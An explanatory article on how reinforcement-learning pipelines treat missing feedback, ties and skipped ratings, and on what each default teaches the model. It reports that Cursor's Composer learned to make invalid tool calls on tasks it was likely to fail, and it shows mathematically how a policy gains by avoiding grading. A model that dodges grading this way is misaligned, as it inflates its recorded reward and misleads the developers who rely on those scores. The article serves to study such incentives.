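# How training pipelines encode missing feedback and what the defaults teach models

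## What is missing feedback, and what do training pipelines put in its place?

Missing feedback is the lack of a usable label for something a model has produced. Developers train AI models partly on judgements of their output, such as a person's rating, a choice between two answers, the result of a software test, or a click. Much of the output never gets a judgement. Each training update is a calculation on numbers, so the pipeline, the software that runs the training, needs a rule for the gaps. It may fill in a fixed value, treat a missing response as disapproval, exclude the output from the calculation, or predict what the judgement would have been.

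The rule can change what a model does. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, which makes a programming assistant. Cursor's model, Composer, calls tools to do things like read files, and the pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

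### How feedback trains a model

A language model gives each possible output a probability. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the model being trained is called the policy. Training on feedback makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people indirectly. The RLHF Book sets out the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a model to answer questions. They then collect human preferences, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model takes in a piece of text and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find it. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward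 model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers with higher scores. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward under an estimate of the reward function, because nobody has access to the true one.

A raw score is hard to learn from by itself. A reward of 0.7 is better than usual on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.4, but worse than usual where it usually gets 0.9. Many algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is the expected reward, and call the difference the advantage. A positive advantage makes an output more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero does neither.

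Some tasks need no human judge, because a program can check the answer. NVIDIA's *rl/nemo_rl/rlvr*, a manual page for the chipmaker's training software, gives code with unit tests and mathematics problems with known solutions as examples. The name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the page pairs it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source version, explains the steps. The policy writes a group of attempts at one prompt, the checker scores each attempt, and the group's average serves as the baseline. The algorithm then divides by the spread of the scores:

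advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.46, gives advantages of roughly +1.6 and −0.5. If all eight attempts had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Because each score is compared with the group average, a number filled in for one attempt also changes the advantages of the other seven.

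### How a label goes missing

Labels are missing for largely unrelated reasons. A paid rater skips a comparison because the two answers seem equally good, or because they don't know the subject well enough to judge. More often there is no paid rater, and a user reads the answer and closes the window without rating it.

Developers would like to learn from such users anyway. Metz and colleagues draw on an older distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, which a system infers from what people do. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of a chatbot user copying a useful answer into a document or sharing an attractive travel plan with friends. But the absence of such an act means different things in different contexts. People who ask factual questions often copy a satisfying answer, while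 people in open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, whether or not they are satisfied.

Sometimes the outcome is not yet known. Cursor judges Composer partly by whether the code it writes stays in the user's codebase, which can't be known on the day it is written. Until the outcome is known, the pipeline has only a censored label, which records that the code has not been removed so far. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer now gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect the wait to grow as models take on longer tasks in the background and users check in every few hours or less often.

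Automatic checking can also leave feedback missing. A length limit may stop an attempt before it reaches an answer. This is called truncation, as distinct from termination, where the attempt ends because the task itself has ended. Or the grader may fail on a complete attempt because it crashes, runs out of time or cannot read the format, even though the answer may well be correct.

### Four ways to encode a blank

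Suppose four users ask a chatbot the same question and receive answers A, B, C and D. Each user can press thumbs up (recorded as +1) or thumbs down (−1). A and B each get a thumbs up, C gets a thumbs down, and the user who received D presses nothing.

A constant fill writes a fixed number into the blank, here 0. An implicit negative treats D as bad because nobody marked it good, so D gets −1. Dropping, or masking, leaves D out, so the average covers only the other three answers. Finally, a predicted value comes from a reward model trained on earlier ratings, which estimates what the user would have pressed, say +0.6. Statisticians use the term imputation for filling a blank with either a constant or a prediction. The table gives the resulting advantages as plain differences from the group average.

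| Rule for the blank | Value for D | Group average | Advantage of A and B | Advantage of C | Advantage of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fill | 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Implicit negative | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dropping | none | 0.33 | +0.67 | −1.33 | none |
| Predicted value | +0.6 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

D's user gave no feedback in any of the four cases, but training makes D's answer slightly less probable with the constant fill, much less probable with the implicit negative, and more probable with the prediction. Dropping D has no direct effect on the answer's probability.

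The meaning of a constant filled in for missing feedback depends on the scoring scale. On a scale from −1 to +1, zero is the midpoint, so it looks neutral. But if a checker gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the same zero means "wrong", and the constant fill is indistinguishable from an implicit negative.

A pipeline can drop an attempt in more than one way. The table leaves D out of both the average and the update, but a pipeline can instead leave D out of the update and still count its recorded score in the average. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the code behind the manual, does this when its option for masking truncated attempts is on. The policy then doesn't train on a truncated attempt's text, but the attempt's reward still helps set the baseline for the rest of the group.

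Ordinary RLHF relies on the predicted value throughout. People label a limited set of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them predicts a score for everything the policy writes afterward. The RLHF Book warns that this score is at best a proxy, and that training can optimize a policy too far toward it.

### The rule a pipeline has without stating one

Even a team that has never discussed missing feedback has a rule for it, because its code does something when feedback is missing. If the math grader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* (2025) hits an error or a timeout, the code returns 0.0, the same score as for a wrong answer, and then generates the message "Environment: incorrect". A later function, which also computes the accuracy figures, sets the reward to zero for any attempt that did not end properly.

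The same library also allows other choices. In NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, each training example has a multiplier for its loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), and a multiplier of 0 masks out an invalid example. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* lists optional settings for the advantage of invalid tool calls and of malformed thinking, so engineers can set a rule for those cases but don't have to.

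Readers cannot always tell from the documentation how a pipeline handles missing feedback, either. Hugging Face's trainer accepts several reward functions at once, and a function may return "None" where it does not apply. According to the manual, the trainer ignores these values, which is accurate as long as at least one function returns a number. If none does, the code logs a warning and continues, and the result depends on a setting. Under one setting, the code adds up the available rewards, gets 0 because there are none, and counts that 0 in the group average, which amounts to a constant fill. Under the other, it compares each function's scores with their own average before adding them up, and the unscored attempt gets an advantage of zero, which comes close to dropping it.

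An example in the manual accidentally causes this. It mixes mathematics and coding prompts and provides a reward function for each. The dataset labels the coding prompts "code", but the coding function checks for "coding", so both functions return None on every coding prompt. Each attempt then has a total of 0, which is also its group's average. The policy therefore learns nothing about coding, and the only sign would be the warning in the log.

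### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians met this problem long before chatbots, in surveys and medical studies. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made the data go missing. To state the answer, let x be a prompt, its response, and anything else the pipeline has logged about the exchange. R is the true reward, the label that a complete record would contain. O is 1 when feedback arrives and 0 when it does not. The propensity, e(x), is the probability that O = 1 given x. The pipeline always records x and O, but it records R only when O = 1.

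Feedback is missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of getting it depends on neither x nor R:

P(O = 1 | x, R) = c, the same constant for every output

A chatbot operator might pick one conversation in fifty at random and have a rater score it. The other forty-nine are unlabeled purely by chance, so the missing labels shrink the dataset without biasing it. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a more everyday example, a weighing scale whose batteries have run out.

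Feedback is missing at random (MAR) when the chance may vary with x but, once x is known, not with R:

P(O = 1 | x, R) = e(x)

Suppose the operator has raters score half of all coding answers and a twentieth of all other answers, again chosen at random. Poems are then less likely to be labeled than programs, but good and bad poems are equally likely to be labeled. Because the pipeline records which prompts asked for code, an analyst can correct for the imbalance.

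The remaining case is missing not at random (MNAR), in which the chance of feedback still depends on R after x is fixed. Suppose 10% of users who find an answer bad press a button to rate it, but only 2% of those who find it good do. If users split evenly over the answer, its propensity e(x) is 6%, an average that doesn't show the difference between the two groups, and the ratings received make the answer look worse than it is.

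*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions MCAR, although textbooks usually credit him with the whole scheme, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* does. Rubin wrote instead about data that are "observed at random", and one later definition of MCAR combines that condition with MAR. He showed that an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the missingness process if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are distinct from those under study. Inference based on repeated sampling also required the data to be observed at random.

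Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians use "missing at random" (MAR) in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over whether a dataset with no gaps was MAR. Heitjan said it was, because nothing was missing, while Diggle said it was not, because the chance of recording a value had depended on the value. The formulas above use the broader sense, which is more useful for a pipeline that keeps collecting feedback on new outputs.

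Strictly, MNAR also requires that R can vary when x stays the same, as it does when two users disagree about one answer. For a sum with a single correct result, x determines R, so any dependence of missingness on R is also a dependence on x, and the MAR condition formally holds. But if the grader fails on every answer of a certain form, the pipeline still has no labelled examples of that form to learn from.

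Whether missing feedback is MAR or MNAR depends partly on what the pipeline logs. Suppose experts rate a chatbot's answers more often than beginners do, and more harshly. If the log records who is an expert, that fact is part of x, and the feedback can be MAR. Otherwise it is MNAR, because harsh ratings are more likely to be submitted than kind ones and nothing in the data explains why. This is why *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests finding out more about the causes of the gaps when data are MNAR. The other remedy it suggests is to test how much the results change under different assumptions about them.

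## When does the default change what the model is trained to do?

The default affects the average the model learns, and whether that average is the one the developers wanted depends on why feedback is missing. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model fitted by squared error learns, for each x, the mean of the numbers the pipeline recorded for it. We can therefore work out what a default trains the model to predict by writing down the number the pipeline records and taking its average for each x.

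### The target of each default

Zero fill records R when feedback arrives and 0 when it does not. Both cases fit in the product O·R, which is how Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, define an observed reward. Its average is

E[O·R | x] = e(x) · E[R | x, O = 1]

or the chance of feedback times the mean reward among the outputs that got it. Under MAR, outputs with and without feedback have the same mean reward once x is known, so the target becomes e(x) · E[R | x], the propensity times the true mean.

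*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) models the probability of a click as this product, with the probability that the user saw the item multiplied by the probability that the item suits the user. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* uses the same form for chatbots, where a copy is recorded only if the user is satisfied and also acts. Saito and colleagues use "missing not at random" to mean that exposure differs from item to item, but they assume that exposure is independent of relevance for a given user and item, which is MAR in Rubin's scheme.

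Dropping missing rewards means averaging only the ones that arrived, so the target is E[R | x, O = 1]. This equals the true mean under MAR but generally not under MNAR, as Wei and colleagues illustrate with an example from marketing. A customer clicks an advertisement on a phone and later buys on a computer, so the tracking system loses the sale. This happens more often with expensive purchases, while visits without a purchase are easy to record. The average of the recorded rewards therefore understates what the advertisement earned.

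Predicting the missing reward does not remove this problem if the prediction comes from the labeled outputs. A reward model trained on those outputs estimates E[R | x, O = 1], so filling in missing rewards with its predictions gives the same average as dropping the unlabeled outputs. Similarly, Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) point out in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that imputing an outcome in a medical study adds no information when only the outcome is missing and no extra variables help predict it. Any selection in which outputs were rated therefore carries over into the reward model's scores for unrated outputs.

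All of these targets differ from the true mean by an amount that follows directly from the definitions:

error = (1 − e(x)) · (value filled in − E[R | x, O = 0])

The error in the estimated mean reward is the share of feedback that is missing times the gap between the filled-in value and the true mean of the missing rewards. Dropping examples with missing feedback is equivalent to filling in E[R | x, O = 1], the mean of the observed rewards for the same x.

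### Plain answers and warm farewells

In an invented example, a chatbot can end a conversation with a plain answer, which satisfies 80% of users, or add a warm farewell, which satisfies 60%. R is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. Users who react press thumbs up or thumbs down honestly, and the rest press nothing. The table gives the score that each default converges to under three reaction patterns.

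| Who reacts | Zero fill: plain | Zero fill: warm | Dropping: plain | Dropping: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) 5% of all users | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (ii) 2% after plain answers, 10% after warm ones | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (iii) Plain: 2% of satisfied and 10% of dissatisfied users. Warm: 10% of satisfied and 5% of dissatisfied users | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

In case (i) the feedback is MCAR, and both defaults rank plain answers first. Zero fill multiplies both true means by 0.05, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.01 but keeps the order.

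In case (ii), feedback is missing at random (MAR). People react five times as often to answers with a warm farewell, whatever they thought of them. With zero fill, the extra reactions raise the average score of these answers to almost four times that of plain answers, even though users like them less. A policy trained on these scores would learn to add warm farewells. Dropping the answers without feedback gives the correct means.

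In case (iii), feedback is missing not at random (MNAR), and dropping the missing feedback also fails. Of every 1,000 users who get a plain answer, 16 of the 800 who are satisfied react, and so do 20 of the 200 who are dissatisfied. The recorded satisfaction rate is 16 out of 36, or 0.44, while the actual rate is 0.80. After a warm farewell, 60 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied users react, so the recorded rate is 0.75.

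Zero fill gives the same scores in cases (ii) and (iii) because only satisfied users' reactions can add to them. For this reason, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of learning without confirmed negatives, defines propensity as the probability that a positive example gets a label. Where the interface has a "like" button but no "dislike" button, dropping examples without feedback is useless because every remaining label is 1, which makes the target 1 for every kind of output. Developers then tend to treat silence as a negative. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on optional "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot sometimes penalized valid refusals, which seldom get that reaction.

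Giving the rare reactions more weight does not correct the ranking. Saito and colleagues analyze weighted matrix factorization, a recommender method that multiplies the loss on every click by one constant. They prove that its loss is biased unless, in effect, every user sees every item. In the example, giving each thumbs up a weight of w changes a zero-fill score of q to wq / (wq + 1 − q). With w = 20, plain answers rise from 0.016 to 0.25 and warm farewells from 0.060 to 0.56. A higher q always produces a higher weighted score, so the order stays wrong for any w. Under MAR, the weights for the two kinds of answer would have to be inversely proportional to their propensities.

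### When the policy influences whether it gets a grade

The reaction rates in the example belong to the users, but the policy chooses which answers they see, and in other settings it has more direct control. A model that writes code can produce a file that the test program cannot read. Suppose the pipeline gives every ungraded output a fixed reward c. Training then maximizes

E[O·R + (1 − O)·c] = c + P(O = 1) · (E[R | O = 1] − c)

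Being graded therefore raises the policy's expected recorded reward only if the expected graded reward exceeds c. If it is less than c, the policy can raise its expected recorded reward by making its output impossible to grade.

Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of solving a programming problem, and an unreadable file receives the fill value c = 0. If a correct program earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3, which is better than submitting an unreadable file. If a correct program earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1, the expected reward is −0.4, so the unreadable file is better. On this second scale, an attempt is better only when the chance of success is above 50%. The tests and the policy's ability are the same in both cases, but the fill value is the lowest reward on the first scale and the midpoint of the second.

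Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, found the same sensitivity in learning from old logs. They estimate a new policy's average loss by weighting each logged output's loss by how much more or less often the new policy would produce that output, then averaging. Outputs outside the log contribute nothing, which amounts to giving them a loss of zero. If all real losses are zero or higher, a policy that avoids every logged output gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score. Adding a constant to every loss can therefore change which policy scores best, unlike in ordinary supervised learning. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend shifting the losses to run from −1 to 0, so that a missing output counts as the worst possible one and the estimate is conservative.

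A high fill value causes its own problem when an agent explores. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after it pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods start with high estimates for everything untried and lower them as rewards come in. In the corridor, such an agent walks to the small coin without pushing the button, sees no reward, and so never lowers its estimate for that coin. It keeps collecting the small coin and never learns that the large one is better.

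*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) compares optimism about unseen rewards with assuming the worst. In its example, one door leads to gold bars, another leads to a snake, and a third has a result the agent can never see. An optimistic agent keeps trying the third door forever. An agent that assumes the lowest reward eventually avoids it, even if it hides a treasure worth more than the gold. Kazemipour and colleagues defend the cautious choice as the best guarantee against the worst case, but they add a separate exploration process because caution alone could make the agent miss rewards it would have seen with more effort.

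In both sets of experiments, the reward exists even when the agent cannot see it. The best policy in the corridor takes the large coin and leaves the button alone. Parisi and colleagues therefore record an unseen reward with a special symbol and use zero only for rewards that really are zero, a distinction that is lost when missing rewards are filled with a constant. Wei and colleagues similarly object to methods that penalize missing data, because the penalty can move an evaluation away from the reward that the policy would have earned with complete records.

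A fill value can also help in the chatbot example. With a fill of c in case (ii), plain answers score 0.016 + 0.98c and warm farewells score 0.060 + 0.90c, so plain answers rank first whenever c is above 0.55. Under MAR, any c between the true means of 0.60 and 0.80 gives the right order whatever the reaction rates, because each score lies between c and its own true mean. But a developer who knew which c to choose would already know a good deal about the answer, and with many kinds of output, no single constant lies between every pair of means. In case (iii), no constant works, because plain answers score 0.016 + 0.964c and warm farewells score 0.060 + 0.920c, which puts warm farewells ahead for every c below 1, the top of the scale, where the two tie.

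### Dropping a sample is the same as giving it the baseline reward

Dropping seems to avoid the choice of a fill value. In a policy-gradient update, the kind of training step that GRPO uses, it makes the choice implicitly. For N outputs, a simple form of the update is

update = (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ − b) · gᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward of output i, b is the baseline, and gᵢ is the change to the model's parameters that would make output i more probable. If an output has no feedback and the pipeline fills in rᵢ = b, its advantage is zero and its term vanishes. If the pipeline drops the output, its term is also absent. The remaining terms are identical as long as b is the same, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in whether the sum is divided by N or by the number of outputs kept.

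The earlier thumbs-up example confirms this. Dropping D, the answer without a reaction, gave a group average of 0.33. Filling in 0.33 for D keeps that average, so the other three advantages don't change and D's is zero. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, adding a score equal to the average makes the standard deviation smaller, which enlarges the other three advantages by the same factor.

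*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, includes a lemma showing that removing an output with zero advantage leaves the group's expected gradient unchanged if the sum is still divided by the original group size. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, measured what happens when the divisor shrinks too. They trained a language model on simulated household tasks, where about 40% of the attempts had zero advantage because every attempt in their group earned the same reward. Their method stopped many of these groups early and removed them from the batch, which cut the share to about 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as large. If the zero-advantage attempts only diluted the average, the gradient would have grown by a factor of 0.72 / 0.60, or 1.20. Zhai and Wang attribute a gain of 2.5 percentage points on unseen tasks to the larger gradient,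 so the rescaling can matter in practice, much as a higher learning rate would.

The identity covers only the part of the update that comes from reward. Many pipelines also penalize the policy for drifting too far from its starting point. An output with zero advantage still contributes to that penalty, but a dropped output may not.

Dropping an attempt has the same effect as filling in the baseline as its reward, so the rule for fill values applies with c = b, and being graded helps only when the expected graded reward is above the baseline. Suppose half of a policy's attempts at a problem begin well and succeed 60% of the time if finished, while the other half begin badly and succeed 10% of the time. If the policy finishes them all, its average reward is 0.35, which is also the baseline. Finishing a bad start then has an expected advantage of 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25, while ending it with an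 invalid tool call that the pipeline discards has an advantage of zero. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to finish after a bad start and more likely to make the invalid call.

If every bad start ends that way, the average reward among graded attempts rises from 0.35 to 0.60, while the share of attempts that solve the problem falls from 35% to 30%. This is consistent with the invalid tool calls that Jackson and colleagues saw from Composer. A reward of 0 for the invalid call would have removed the incentive, because finishing a bad start still earns 0.10 on average.

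The training objective depends on whether the baseline includes the ungraded attempts. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the pipeline excludes length-truncated attempts from both the policy update and the baseline, training maximizes the expected reward among completed attempts and does not directly reward a higher completion rate.

### When a default does no harm

A default does not change what the model is trained to do if it equals the true mean of the missing rewards. If correct answers earn 1 and an invalid tool call accomplishes nothing, the call's true reward is 0, so a default of 0 is correct. The same default is wrong for a good answer that has no score because the grader crashed. A pipeline that records both events only as "no score" cannot give each the right reward.

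The error from missing feedback can be too small to matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, losing feedback on 1% of outputs changes the average reward by at most 0.01, whatever the default. Zhou and colleagues prove a comparable bound for dropping attempts that are cut off. With a fixed baseline and bounded gradient terms, the average update over completed attempts differs from the average over all attempts by an amount at most proportional to the share cut off. But the bound for each kind of output depends on the share missing within that kind. A grader that fails on 1% of all answers may fail on every answer written in one format. The share can also grow during training if the policy gains from avoiding a grade.

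Larger errors can still be harmless if they don't change the order of the outputs being compared. Under MAR, zero fill keeps the right order when those outputs have the same propensity. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the order can be affected if users react more to one style of answer than to another for the same question, but not if they react more to coding questions than to requests for poems. A reward model that ranks answers across different prompts also needs equal propensities across those prompts.

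Even then, zero fill needs more data than dropping, because the silent conversations add many zeros that carry no information about satisfaction. In case (i), the gap between plain and warm answers equals one standard error after about 675 conversations of each kind with zero fill, but after about 200 with dropping.

Dropping can preserve comparisons even under MNAR. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, give the condition for outcomes with two values. In the notation used here, it is

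P(O = 1 | x, R) = s(x) · t(R)

The chance of feedback has to be the product of two factors, one that depends only on the output and one that depends only on the reward. Dropping examples without feedback then gets the overall level wrong but preserves the ratio between the odds for any two kinds of output, and therefore their order. Medical researchers rely on this when they recruit patients with a disease at a much higher rate than healthy people.

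Case (iii) fails because the ratio between satisfied and dissatisfied users' reaction rates differs between plain answers and warm farewells. The true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1 for plain answers and 1.5 to 1 for warm farewells. After plain answers, satisfied users react one fifth as often as dissatisfied ones, which cuts the recorded odds to 0.8 to 1. After warm farewells, they react twice as often, which raises the recorded odds to 3 to 1. If they had reacted one fifth as often in both cases, the recorded odds would have been 0.8 to 1 and 0.3 to 1. Both are far too low, but plain answers would still rank first.

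Hughes and colleagues warn that this exception fails if the binary outcome stands for something continuous and the chance of feedback depends on the continuous version. Satisfaction is probably like that, since a furious user seems more likely to press thumbs down than a mildly disappointed one. Hughes and colleagues also note that the exception is specific to logistic regression. In linear regression, a natural choice for star ratings, dropping the unrated examples generally causes bias when missingness depends on the outcome.

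These results all assume a model flexible enough to learn a separate value for each x. Bartlett and colleagues explain that a model that is too simple averages over the complete records, so its estimates depend on which records are complete. They expect the extra bias to be small if the model is only slightly wrong. Even under MAR, then, ratings concentrated on one kind of prompt can distort a reward model's scores on other kinds of prompts.

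If the pipeline records whether each user reacted, a developer can compare the reaction rates for plain and warm answers, and a large difference is a reason to avoid zero fill. No such check exists for dropping, because observed data alone cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR, as Hughes and colleagues note. In case (iii), the log for plain answers contains 1.6% thumbs up, 2% thumbs down and 96.4% silence. A chatbot that satisfied only 44% of its users, with 3.6% of them reacting regardless of how they felt, would produce the same log.

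## How do human preference datasets record ties, skips and unlabelled steps?

People who compare two answers to train a reward model sometimes find them equally good or cannot judge them. In a related kind of dataset, raters mark a long solution step by step and stop partway. The standard statistical model of comparisons allows only a winner and a loser, so every dataset needs a rule for the other cases.

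### Why the standard model has no ties

In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, each answer has a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, d = r_A − r_B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

When answers A and B have the same score, the model gives A a 50% chance of winning. When A's score is 2 points higher, that chance is 88%. B gets the remaining probability, which leaves none for "equal" or "cannot say", even when the scores are identical.

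Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ · log σ(d) − (1 − μ) · log σ(−d)

where μ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. The formula also accepts values in between, so a pipeline can record a tie as μ = ½. It has no value for "cannot say".

### From half-and-half labels to discarded pairs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers recorded ties in the database as labels split equally between the two clips and left out "can't tell" responses.

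The second rule can favour some behaviours over others. For a task in which a robot balances a pendulum, the instructions warned of many "can't tells" when the pendulum was off the screen. They added that a visible pendulum that had not fallen was better than one out of view. They gave no other rule for comparing off-screen clips, so the recorded data would tend to push the policy towards keeping the pendulum in view.

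*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to answer questions by browsing the web. Raters compared answers on a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle, and the pipeline gave ties a 50% label. Raters could also flag a question that made no sense or that the model should not answer, and skip the comparison. Near the end of the project, the team removed these flags because it felt raters were overusing them. The amount of missing feedback therefore depends partly on how easily the interface lets raters skip.

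OpenAI changed the rule for ties in InstructGPT, dropping them from reward-model training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the pipeline split each ranking into pairs. The interface encouraged labelers to tie answers of similar quality. Dropping a tie loses less information from a ranking than from a single comparison. If a labeler puts A first, B and C level, and D last, five of the six pairs remain, and they show that B and C both lose to A and beat D. If B and C had been the only answers, no pairs would remain.

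Meta didn't give its raters a tie option. For *Llama 2* (2023), they had to choose an answer and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last option doesn't distinguish raters who found the answers nearly equal from raters who didn't know which was better. Meta trained the reward model on all four levels, with a loss that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept a four-level scale but used only pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. It also removed the larger-gap requirement, which had helped less as the dataset grew.

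More recent recipes move some of these decisions away from human raters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models label preference pairs using an adapted version of the human raters' guidelines and up to eight worked examples. Each pair also comes with notes on, for example, how controversial the task is. A language model can report a tie only if the prompt and label format allow one, just as a human rater can only if the interface does. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, instead trains a reward model that gives ties their own probability. It reports that a plain Bradley-Terry model often assigns sizeable score gaps to tied pairs. Two recipes are too few to show what is usual now.

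### What a tie does to the scores

With μ = ½, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(d) − ½. This is zero only when d = 0, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. At a gap of 2, the slope is 0.38 for a tie and −0.12 for another win by A, so a tie narrows the gap about three times as strongly as another win widens it. The loss on a tie never falls below log 2, about 0.69, so adding ties can raise the average loss without making the reward model worse.

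A dropped tie has no direct effect on the reward gap between its two answers, so the gap depends on what the reward model learned from other pairs. Suppose two answers are equally good but only one uses bullet points. If answers with bullet points won elsewhere in the data, the reward model will probably prefer that one here too, and dropping the tie removes the example that would have corrected this preference.

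Statisticians have long had models with a third outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapt two of them. Writing λ for exp(r), the probability that A wins is

Rao-Kupper (1967): λ_A / (λ_A + ν·λ_B)

Davidson (1970): λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and ties get the remaining probability. In both models, a larger ν means more ties. Rao and Kupper assumed that a rater declares a tie when the difference is below the threshold they can perceive. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at λ_A / λ_B, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

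With these formulas, we can calculate how the simpler rules distort the scores. We assume a true gap of 0.69, which makes λ_A twice λ_B, and choose ν so that equally good answers tie half the time (3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson). The last two columns give the gap that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from many such judgements.

| How raters behave | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties count as half |
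|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 34% | 49% | 17% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Rao-Kupper | 40% | 46% | 14% | 1.03 | 0.53 |

If raters follow Davidson's model, dropping ties gives the correct gap and half-labels give half of it. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties overstates the gap and half-labels understate it. A scores higher in every case, so a system that picks the higher-scoring answer would make the same choice. The size of the gap matters when training weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every gap then has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

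### An experiment with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by the change in its log probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant β. It then puts the difference between two answers' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

For Chinese-to-English translation, the team had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO can't represent ties, so when training with it, the team recorded each tied pair as a win for the translation with the slightly higher score. The modified versions of DPO used the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas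 to represent ties.

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results in two translation tasks and in summarization. The modified versions avoided this decline and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

The models differed more in how they scored new pairs. The table gives results for β = 0.1, using the Rao-Kupper rule to determine whether a gap counts as a tie.

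| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs entered as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, tied pairs entered as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

On most ties, the model trained only on clear pairs was almost certain that one translation was better. Its average gap on ties was near zero because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. Dropping ties therefore taught it to be confident even when two translations were almost equally good. The experiment did not test half-and-half labels, and its ties came from an automatic measure, so the results may not apply to ties judged by people.

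### Is a close call noise or information?

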